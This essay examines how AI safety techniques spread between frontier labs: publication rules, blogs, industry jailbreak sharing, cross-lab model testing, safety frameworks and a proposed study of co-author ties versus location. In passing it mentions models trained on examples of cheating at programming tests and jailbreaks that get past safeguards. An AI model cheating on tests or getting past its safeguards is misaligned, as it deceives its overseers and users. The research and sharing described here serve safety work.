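Little is publicly known about the labs' publication rules. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had started to delay "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months and to require approval from several staff members. Anthropic has said since 2023 that it generally doesn't publish research that makes models more capable. Its safety researchers say they are mostly free to publish, although teams consider whether a paper is worth the effort.

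Some techniques spread in less than six months, as DPO did when it reached Hugging Face. If an embargo had delayed the DPO paper while its inventors discussed the technique with friends at other labs, one of those labs could have published first. The published record would then wrongly show the technique spreading from that lab to the inventors.

The main reason to publish safety techniques is that other labs would otherwise go without them. A safeguard that stays at OpenAI doesn't protect people who use Gemini, and researchers at Google may spend months rediscovering it. Publishing also lets outsiders check the work, though they may rarely do so. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Ten papers read by one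 person is a tiny sample, but even the top of the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check is only 28%. Unpublished work presumably gets even less checking.

The case for withholding research is strongest for attacks that nobody can yet stop, and much weaker for defences that work even when attackers understand them. It also depends on who would read the research. A jailbreak that would be dangerous on a public website may be purely beneficial when shared with another lab's safety team. Navaie proposes four levels of disclosure, so that researchers with a sensitive result have options besides publishing everything or nothing.

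### The informal record

Much of what labs make public never appears in a journal. When a frontier lab releases a model, it usually publishes a long report on the tests it ran and the safeguards it added. Labs also post research on their own websites. One entry on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes training a model on examples of cheating at programming tests, with prompts that explicitly asked for the cheating. The model did not learn to cheat, presumably because the prompts made cheating a case of following instructions. An engineer at another lab could read the post and try the technique the same day.

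The Alignment Forum is a moderated website where researchers from labs, universities and non-profits post their work and argue in the comments. It contributed a lot to work on sparse autoencoders. Conjecture's early results, Neel Nanda's replication of Anthropic's study and his team's later decision to make the technique a lower priority all appeared there. Someone who read only journals and conference papers would have missed all three posts.

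Code, datasets and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) can spread a technique and leave even less trace. Anthropic has released Petri, a tool that uses AI agents to build test situations for another model. A lab that runs Petri on its own model has adopted a testing technique, but the only evidence may be a download, and public download counts don't identify the downloader.

Citation databases record some of the borrowing between labs. Web of Science and Scopus mainly cover journals, books and conference proceedings. Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar also include most preprints and some of the labs' longer reports. A blog post can appear in any of them if an indexed paper cites it, but the post's own links to earlier work usually don't count as citations. A database may therefore show that a university paper drew on Anthropic's blog, but not that the blog drew on university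 research. Many model reports name a company as the author, which makes co-author networks harder to map too.

Knowledge can also leave a lab through the model itself. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, told a committee of the US Congress that distillation transfers a model's abilities but not its safeguards. This is slightly overstated, because a model trained on another model's refusals will probably learn to refuse some things, unless its developers remove the refusals from the data. A company that distils a rival's model against the terms of service is unlikely to cite the source.

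### Private sharing through the Frontier Model Forum

Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the group's list of news. Its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a voluntary agreement to share information that all six companies signed in March 2025.

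The agreement covers weaknesses in models such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model, and dangerous abilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The companies may use what they learn only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the permitted uses, including safety research, testing, and generating training data to fix known gaps in a model's safety.

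None of these categories is a safety technique. If Microsoft learns through the Forum that a certain kind of prompt gets past Claude's safeguards, it still has to work out how to stop that prompt from working on its own models. But the companies seem to have gone further. According to the Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress report, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, they have shared "enhanced safety protocols" as well as collections of jailbreaks. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop datasets for testing how models handle biology and cybersecurity prompts that have both harmless and dangerous uses. These tests also count as shared techniques if several labs run them.

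The Frontier Model Forum wrote in May 2026 that the agreement had led to concrete improvements at member companies, without giving an example or saying how many there were. The six companies probably fixed something after sharing jailbreaks for a year, but the Forum is an industry group reporting on its own scheme, and outsiders can't tell whether the improvements were large or small.

The Forum also passes on published work. Before the agreement, it told researchers at other companies about jailbreaks that Anthropic had published and about OpenAI's reports on malicious users. If one of those researchers later cited Anthropic's paper, it would look as if they had found it through wide reading rather than in a briefing.

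Companies are still wary of saying too much. The Frontier Model Forum warns that sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear it will lead to penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. Competition law is a particular worry, because private exchanges between rivals can look like collusion. Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law. He also recommended building on trusted relationships instead of creating new institutions. Formal sharing may therefore work best between people who already know each other, in which case it extends personal ties more than it replaces them.

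The Forum plans to try sharing with frontier AI companies that aren't members, and to distribute safety tools that are too sensitive to publish. Muncaster (2026) reports in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that another industry group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, is planning a Shared AI Findings Exchange.

### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results together in August. Both relaxed some of their models' safeguards to allow the tests. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (OpenAI, 2025), and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

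In OpenAI's tests, Claude obeyed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but it resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On questions meant to catch made-up facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made up more. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that o3 was the most robust in Anthropic's tests, while OpenAI's other three models were more willing to help with misuse, such as making drugs. None of the models seemed seriously misaligned.

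The labs exchanged findings, but there is less evidence that they exchanged techniques. OpenAI wrote that it was valuable that some of Anthropic's tests covered unusual ground, such as whistleblowing and "Bizarre Behavior", but it did not announce that it would add those tests to its own. It mostly described Anthropic's results as confirming priorities it already had. It also pointed to improvements in GPT-5, but GPT-5 came out in early August, so that work was probably well under way before the exercise could influence it.

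The labs wrote separate reports on the exercise, so it would not create any co-authorship ties between them, even though their staff had worked together. It also provides little evidence about whether distance matters. OpenAI tested Claude over the internet, through the same public interface that any customer uses, and could have done so from anywhere. But the two companies are in the same city and several of Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, which may have made it easier to agree to the exercise.

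OpenAI suggested that more standardised testing tools would make a repeat easier, and that government bodies such as UK AISI could help.

### The planned standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want an organisation that would set common rules for such tests. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed one in July 2026, modelled on FINRA, the private body that regulates American brokerage firms. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that the three companies were working on the idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they were going ahead without the federal oversight they had first wanted, and that they hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. In early December 2026 there was no public sign of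 a launch.

The proposed body's working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's report, gives the most detail about its proposed work. The body would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, specify how labs should carry out their voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. The working group had not decided whether the body should run tests itself, or how it would divide the work with CAISI, the US government's testing centre. The companies have not said what powers it would have to enforce its rules, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

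If it works, labs will adopt the same tests because the rules require them, regardless of whom their staff know or where they live. Personal ties could still influence which tests the rules include. The possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who was on the original RLHF team. 李 adds that the group had not yet approached everyone on its list.

Membership is also in dispute. The first round of assessments would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models. The chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, has accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. A lab that helps write a test will know what it contains long before it takes effect, while a lab outside the group may learn about it from the finished rules.

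### How written safety frameworks spread

A safety framework is a company's written policy on what it will do as its models become more dangerous. A typical one works like this:

1. Name an ability that would cause serious harm, such as helping a beginner make a biological weapon.
2. Set a threshold for that ability, and test models against it.
3. If a model reaches the threshold, add specified safeguards before releasing it, or don't release it.

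A framework mostly specifies when a lab must use techniques such as filters and dangerous-capability tests, so it is not quite a safety technique itself. But as more labs adopt a framework, more of them should need those techniques.

Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Imitation probably explains much of this. The documents were public, the three labs shared many former colleagues, and the later frameworks used the same basic idea. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026) describes a "recognisable documentary grammar" that such policies now share, running from thresholds and tests to safeguards, internal review and selective disclosure.

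Even at this stage, companies were under pressure. The British government asked leading labs to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists 12 companies that had published frameworks by December 2025.

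The companies had agreed to publish frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and the timing suggests that this promise mattered. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft all released frameworks in the first half of that month, and xAI released a draft. Cohere is in Toronto and G42 is in Abu Dhabi, so proximity can't explain why they published within days of each other. Co-authorship could explain the timing only if it happened to influence all of these companies in the same two weeks.

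Public promises have limits too. Eight of the 20 companies still had no framework on METR's list in December 2025. Mistral and Z.ai both signed up at Seoul, yet in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still called on them to publish one. A company can also copy the form of a framework without much of its content. In the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), reviewers found that xAI had set numerical thresholds but had not specified how crossing one would lead to safeguards.

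Legal requirements came last, with the European Union's duties for developers of general-purpose models taking effect in August 2025. A voluntary code helps companies comply, and its measures resemble the earlier frameworks. Companies that sign the code must decide whether to develop and release a model based on whether its risks are acceptable, and must state who is responsible for managing those risks (Future of Life Institute, 2025). California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish and follow a framework since January 2026.

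Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all issued new versions of their frameworks between April and September 2025. They may have done so because these laws were approaching, or because more capable models were being released. The documents that companies wrote specifically for the law are clearer evidence of its influence. The website TensorFeed reports that Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025, and that OpenAI similarly separated its voluntary and legal policies in May 2026. OpenAI may have copied the idea from Anthropic, but both companies had to satisfy the same statute.

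TensorFeed argues that legal frameworks are harder to abandon, since a company can rewrite a voluntary one the night before a launch. Events in 2026 partly support this. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous thresholds. Some had made a pause depend on what competitors did. The same companies were publishing longer frameworks as legal deadlines approached, which suggests that the law got them to write more but not to keep their hardest promises. SB 53 requires a framework but not a promise to pause.

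Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against AI risks and that several of its seven reviewers share its concerns. This matters more for the grades, which depend on the reviewers' judgment, than for the finding about pauses, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new versions of a policy.

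The retreat may have spread between labs too. A company that promises to pause only if its rivals do has to watch what its rivals promise, and it can copy a loophole from a public document as easily as a safeguard. Meanwhile, companies are still making new pledges. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that agreed to ten principles for responsible AI in December 2026, after King Charles invited participants to a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland.

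### What a count of citations and co-authors would get wrong

Channels that rarely leave a citation, such as briefings and borrowed code, could make co-authors look more important than they are. Suppose that techniques pass between labs 100 times in a year, 40 times between co-authors and 60 times by other routes. Half of the 40 lead to a citation, because people who write papers together tend to keep writing papers, but only six of the 60 do. A citation study would find 26 cases, 20 of them (77%) between co-authors, although the true share was 40%.

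Missing ties would push the result in the opposite direction. The OpenAI and Anthropic staff who arranged the joint tests would count as strangers if they had never written a paper together. If one lab later cited the other's tests, the technique would appear to have spread without a personal connection.

The bias for place is just as hard to predict. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff has said that breakthroughs tend to spread informally. If that happens mostly over lunch in San Francisco, citations will miss it and make proximity look less important than it is. A study that recorded adoption directly might overstate its importance. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum have their headquarters on the west coast of the United States. If the Forum warned them about a new jailbreak and they all blocked it within a week, proximity would seem to explain how quickly the warning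 spread. If a lab in Paris found out a month later because it wasn't a member, the delay would seem to be due to distance.

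## What study could separate ties from place?

No published study appears to have directly tested whether safety techniques spread between labs through co-authors or through proximity. The closest work maps who writes papers with whom but doesn't track which techniques anyone adopted as a result.

*What holds AI safety together?*, a paper by Columbia University students, leaves citations out of its network. The students found citations too ambiguous and too hard to weight by age, and they wanted to study collaboration rather than influence. That was sensible for their project, but a test of this claim has to measure influence.

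Researchers have studied how ideas spread in other parts of computer science. *Innovation adoption* (2021) followed an algorithm called LDA, which sorts documents by topic, and counted each citation as an adoption. It used co-authorship to work out who had passed the algorithm to whom. This method assumes that ideas spread through co-authors, so it credits a co-author even if the adopter learned about LDA from a textbook. *Prestige drives epistemic inequality in the diffusion of scientific ideas* (2018) traced how research topics reached computer science departments, and attributed 88 arrivals (37%) to the hiring of new faculty. The 2018 study is the better model for a study of AI labs, because it starts with an idea and an organisation that doesn't yet work on it.

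### Timing each adoption

A workable study would pair each technique with each lab that has not yet adopted it, and measure the months until the lab's first documented use. Techniques should enter the study when they first appear, before anyone knows which will spread, and labs that never adopt them should stay in the data. The sample should include blog posts and preprints, because conference papers alone would be a poor source of techniques. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* found only five papers on model organisms (models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave) among 2,328 safety papers.

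A hazard model, which medical researchers often use to study survival times, suits this kind of data:

$$h_{ij}(t) = h_0(t)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\beta_1}{d_{ij}} + \beta_2 F_{ij} + \beta_3 C_{ij} + \beta_4 O_i + \beta_5 K_i\right)$$

- *h<sub>ij</sub>(t)* is the hazard, or roughly the chance that lab *j* adopts technique *i* in month *t* if it hasn't already.
- *h<sub>0</sub>(t)* is the hazard when all the other terms are zero. It can rise as word gets around and fall as the technique becomes outdated.
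- *d<sub>ij</sub>* is the co-author path length between the inventors and the lab's nearest researcher. A direct co-author gives 1/*d* = 1, a co-author's co-author gives 1/2, and no path gives 0. Only papers from before the technique appeared should count, or a collaboration that began because of the technique would look like its cause.
- *F<sub>ij</sub>* is 1 if someone at the lab used to work with an inventor, and 0 otherwise. An inventor who joins the lab also counts, although a large study could give such cases their own term.
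- *C<sub>ij</sub>* is 1 if the lab has relevant staff in the city where the inventors work, wherever its head office is.
- *O<sub>i</sub>* is 1 once the inventors have released their code.
- *K<sub>i</sub>* is the cost of the technique, including computing power and any loss of performance, so *β<sub>5</sub>* should be negative.

Suppose the baseline hazard is 2% a month and *β<sub>1</sub>* is 0.7. A direct co-author roughly doubles the hazard to 4%, which raises the chance of adoption within a year from 22% to 39%. A two-step path raises that chance from 22% to 29%.

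If techniques spread through ties rather than place, *β<sub>1</sub>* or *β<sub>2</sub>* should be clearly positive and *β<sub>3</sub>* close to zero. A term for labs with both a tie and a shared city would also be useful, because Singh found that living nearby added little for inventors who already had close ties.

Labs tend to describe their methods when they release a model, so if a March report doesn't mention DPO and a November report does, the study should treat the adoption date as a range. The study should also measure a lab's delay only from when the lab has a model that the technique could help. RLHF made small models worse at standard tests, so a lab that had only small models in 2020 should not be counted as slow to hear about it.

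### When the tied labs are also the neighbours

The model can separate ties from place only if some labs have a tie to a technique's inventors but are in another city, or are in the same city but have no tie. In this invented example, a study has 40 pairs, each consisting of one technique and one lab. In half of the pairs, the lab has a tie to the inventors, and nearly all of those labs are in the inventors' city. The table shows how many pairs end in the lab adopting the technique within a year.

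| | Same city | Another city |
|---|---|---|
| Tie to the inventors | 12 of 19 | 1 of 1 |
| No tie | 0 of 1 | 4 of 19 |

Neighbouring labs with a co-author tie adopt three times as often as distant labs without one, but this could be due to the tie, the city or both. Only two labs can help separate these explanations, because each has a tie or is nearby, but not both. The distant lab with a tie adopted the technique and the neighbour without one didn't, so ties seem to explain the whole difference. If those two labs had done the opposite, place would seem to explain it, even though the other 38 cases would be the same.

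A larger sample helps, but it has to be much larger. Suppose a tie raises the hazard by 46%, borrowing the increase in the odds of citation that Head and colleagues found with their strictest controls. By a standard formula, a study needs about 220 adoptions to have an 80% chance of detecting this effect, if half the labs have ties and ties are unrelated to place. In the invented example the correlation between ties and place is 0.9, and the number needed rises to about

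$$\frac{220}{1 - 0.9^2} \approx 1{,}160$$

The histories of RLHF, Constitutional AI, DPO and sparse autoencoders supplied ten.

Few labs could provide the rest. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* drew on 35 labs, but many of the organisations it names, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Palisade Research, don't train frontier models. The 20 companies that promised to publish safety frameworks are a more realistic set of adopters. Even if each company adopted every technique the others invented, it would take about 60 techniques to reach 1,160 adoptions.

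Those adoptions would not be independent either, because six labs make only 15 pairs. For every technique, Anthropic and OpenAI are in the same city and have many staff who used to work together, so following 60 techniques between them mostly repeats a single comparison.

The most useful labs to study are therefore those outside San Francisco. Google DeepMind's London researchers have close ties to Anthropic and OpenAI but work across the Atlantic from most of those two companies' staff. The founders of Mistral, which is based in Paris, came from Meta and Google DeepMind and have former colleagues in several countries. Meta also has a research lab in Paris, so the study would have to check where each technique's inventors worked.

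Many Chinese developers probably have few recent co-authors at American labs, so the study could use them to measure how quickly a technique spreads without ties or proximity. It could also compare neighbouring and distant labs within China. DeepSeek and Alibaba are both based in Hangzhou, while Moonshot and Z.ai are in Beijing. If DeepSeek's techniques regularly reached Alibaba before the Beijing labs, even though DeepSeek had equally close ties to all three, that would be evidence for place. However, ETO found that Chinese authors were less prevalent in AI safety research than in AI research overall, at least in articles with English titles or abstracts, so some Chinese labs may be slow to adopt a technique because nobody there works on the problem.

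### Friends who would have jumped anyway

A large and varied sample would still leave the problem of homophily. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, illustrate it with two friends, Ian and Joey, who both jump off a bridge. Ian might jump because Joey inspired him. But they may have become friends because they both like taking risks, or the bridge may be collapsing under them.

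Two labs can be alike in the same way. Suppose that researchers at labs A and B are unusually worried about models that deceive people. They write a paper together because of this shared worry, and later both labs adopt a test for deception. It looks as if the test passed from A to B, but each lab might have adopted it without the other. In the diagram below, *X* is a lab's hidden level of worry, *T* is the tie, and *Y* is the use of the test:

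$$Y_A \leftarrow X_A \rightarrow T_{AB} \leftarrow X_B \rightarrow Y_B$$

If lab A uses the test, it is probably worried about deception. Since A and lab B have a tie, B is probably worried too, so it is more likely to use the test. The two adoptions are correlated even though nothing passed between the labs. Knowing that A went first doesn't show that B got the test from A, because A may just have been more worried.

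Shalizi and Thomas prove that data on ties and behaviour can't in general separate influence from this kind of hidden similarity, however much data there is. To separate them, a researcher has to measure the hidden trait or make strong assumptions about it. Shalizi and Thomas discuss a study in which Aral and colleagues matched users of an online service on 46 characteristics and still could not rule out a 47th that mattered. Researchers have fewer good measurements than that for AI labs.

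Copying can also create misleading differences between places. Shalizi and Thomas simulated two groups whose members mostly befriended people in their own group and copied their friends' choices. Neither group had any preference, yet group membership soon predicted what people chose, and in one run the prediction later reversed. If San Francisco labs copied one another through old friendships, being in the city might similarly appear to make labs favor certain techniques.

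One partial remedy is to compare labs that had already written with a technique's inventor with labs that first did so two years later. Shalizi and Thomas mention a similar comparison by Elwert and Christakis, between the apparent influence of one contact and that of another who could not have had any. If both groups of labs adopt the technique equally early, similarity is probably the reason. If the existing co-authors adopt it much sooner, that is better evidence that the tie helped, although the groups might still differ in other ways.

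Some apparent adoptions are independent discoveries. A carelessly built database would record Anthropic as having adopted sparse autoencoders from Hoagy Cunningham's group, which published a few weeks earlier. The study could check for copied details, such as odd default settings or bugs in code, because a lab that reuses them has almost certainly seen the original. But a lab that rebuilds a technique carefully may leave no such evidence, so this check would miss some adoptions.

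Common causes are a separate problem. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) points out that people with ties tend to share surroundings as well as traits. For AI labs, the most important shared change may be a new type of model. Once several labs had models that wrote out their reasoning before answering, they might all have started checking that reasoning for signs of bad intentions within the same few months, without learning from one another. The hazard model can allow for this by counting a lab only from the month it has such a model. It would be harder to adjust for a local cause, such as a worrying incident that was widely discussed in San Francisco but little known in Paris.

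### Moves that the researchers didn't choose

Economists have avoided some of these problems by studying events that moved people for reasons unrelated to their research. One was the removal of asbestos from the Jussieu university campus in Paris, which began in 1997 and forced labs to move in five waves over 17 years, often at short notice and with little choice about where they went. Catalini (2018), in *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, used 39,527 publications to study what happened when labs got new neighbours.

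Before the moves, labs in the same building were 2.75 times more likely to write papers together than labs in different buildings. Some of that difference must have arisen because labs had arranged to be near their partners. Catalini therefore compared each pair of labs before and after the move. Ending up in the same building made two labs 3.5 times more likely to write a paper together in a given year, although such papers remained rare. The increase took at least two years to appear. There was no sign of it before the move, which suggests that labs had not arranged their moves to join people they already planned to work with.

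Catalini found no significant fall in joint papers when the moves split up labs that had shared a building. But the literature those labs cited in their other papers gradually became less similar, while labs that had moved together cited increasingly similar work. Ties seem to have survived separation better than shared reading did. This is some of the best evidence that place has an effect that ties can't fully replace.

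This evidence is not conclusive. The estimate for separated labs was imprecise and could hide a moderate fall in collaboration. Those labs also had new neighbours, who may have drawn them towards other subjects. Proximity may matter less in AI safety, because the rise in joint papers came mainly from labs that had previously worked on different topics. Labs with similar topics gained little from sharing a building, presumably because they already knew about each other, as two interpretability teams at rival AI companies would.

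Azoulay and colleagues followed life scientists who chose their own moves, so the comparison with scientists who stayed put had to be very close. Each mover's article needed a match from the same journal and year with a similar citation record, and only 10,249 of 40,023 articles had one.

After the move, each article gained about 0.07 extra citations a year from the new location. That is tiny, but by the end of the study the movers' old articles had more than twice as many citations there as the stayers' articles had in a comparable distant place. Part of this gap existed before the move, as it did for the inventors whom companies hired, and the gap had started to widen two years before the move.

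After a scientist moved, citations from the new location can't separate the effect of ties from that of place, because the scientist gained neighbours and colleagues there at the same time. Citations from the old location are more informative, because the scientist had left but the friendships could continue. Citations from articles there held steady, but each of the scientist's old patents received about 0.12 fewer citations a year from new patents. Ties may therefore be a better substitute for proximity in research than in product development.

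Deaths are an even more abrupt break. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang found in *Superstar Extinction* that when a star scientist died, collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8% on average and did not recover. Who was affected depended more on the boundaries of the star's field than on physical or social distance. A study of safety techniques should therefore give subject at least as much weight as ties and place.

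### What an hour in the same room does

Conferences bring people together briefly without requiring them to move or write a paper together. Teplitskiy, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Intentional and serendipitous diffusion of ideas*, studied 25 computer science conferences where people used an app to mark the talks they wanted to see. Sometimes two of those talks were at the same time. If someone wanted to see a paper's presentation but had a clash, they had less chance of seeing it, although they could still read the paper online. The model was roughly

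$$\text{chance of citing} = \text{baseline} + \frac{\tau}{1 + \text{number of clashes}}$$

where *τ* is the effect of being free to see the talk. The baseline depended on both the person and the paper, so neither a popular paper nor a person who cites a lot would distort the result.

When people couldn't see the talk for a paper they had marked, they cited the paper within two years 2.4% of the time. Being free to see the talk raised this by 1.5 percentage points. The gap grew to 2.4 points after five years, so the talks did more than lead people to cite papers sooner. People also became more likely to cite unmarked papers in the same session, and these accidental discoveries made up about 30% of the extra citations. Both effects came mainly from papers close to the person's own work.

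The increase is much smaller than the one Head and colleagues found among mathematicians at conferences, probably in part because Teplitskiy and colleagues compared people who had all said they wanted to see the same talk.

Hurricane Isaac forced the American Political Science Association to cancel its 2012 annual meeting. De Leon and McQuillin's *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact* used the cancellation to measure how conferences affect citations. According to Teplitskiy and colleagues' summary, presenting a paper at the meeting raised its chance of being cited at least once within four years by five percentage points. The University of Kent's *Conference cancelled due to hurricane caused drop in academic output* reports that the cancellation also made would-be attendees 16% less likely to write a paper with one another.

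Companies may learn less easily than academics do. In *Like Stars*, Baruffaldi and Poege (2024) studied 4,800 firms and 6,846 computer science conferences, using direct flights to predict which scientists would attend. A direct flight makes a trip more likely but has little to do with whether a firm needs the scientist's work. Firms were more likely to cite a paper in their patents if it came from a conference they had taken part in. But firms that presented very little and didn't sponsor the event gained nothing measurable, and prominent firms learned most from prominent scientists. Frontier labs are the sort of firm that benefits, but an unknown inventor of a safety technique might struggle to get their attention even in the same building.

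### An equivalent for AI labs

The AI labs don't seem to have experienced anything quite like the Jussieu asbestos removal. The closest equivalent would be a fire or a lost lease that scattered several safety teams across a city, or pushed rivals into one building, regardless of what they were working on. Google presumably didn't gather its Gemini leaders in Mountain View to get closer to Anthropic's safety techniques, which makes the move useful for such a study. But it is one decision by one company, and it moved managers more than safety researchers.

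Ordinary staff moves offer more cases. Some change only the employer, as when a researcher leaves OpenAI for Anthropic in San Francisco, while others change only the city, as when Anthropic transfers someone from San Francisco to London. A study could track the techniques these people published before moving, as Azoulay and colleagues did with articles. If Google DeepMind became quicker to adopt a researcher's old techniques after that researcher transferred to King's Cross, and San Francisco labs didn't, place would be a good explanation. However, people may ask for a transfer because they want to work with someone near the new office.

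The US visa lottery could remove some of that choice, since it allocates many H-1B work visas when applications exceed the annual limit. Two researchers with similar co-authors might accept jobs at the same lab, but one might go to San Francisco and the other to London because of the lottery. The sample would be small, since only a few safety researchers a year are likely to end up abroad for this reason.

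Conferences bring together enough people for such a study, but it would need to measure more than citations. Someone could repeat the study of clashing talks at NeurIPS or ICML and check whether labs later used the techniques. The switch to online conferences in 2020 came too early to help much, because few safety papers appeared at conferences then.

A deliberate experiment may be more practical than waiting for an accident. Catalini cites one in which Boudreau and colleagues randomly put scientists in the same room for a 90-minute session, which made them 75% more likely to apply for a grant together. Constellation or LISA could assign desks by lottery among people who agree to take part, and record which of them had already co-authored papers. After a year, the organisers could ask whose techniques each person had tried, including attempts that failed. This would test how sitting near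 someone affects individual researchers, many of whom don't work at frontier labs, but it would produce far more observations than a study of 20 companies.
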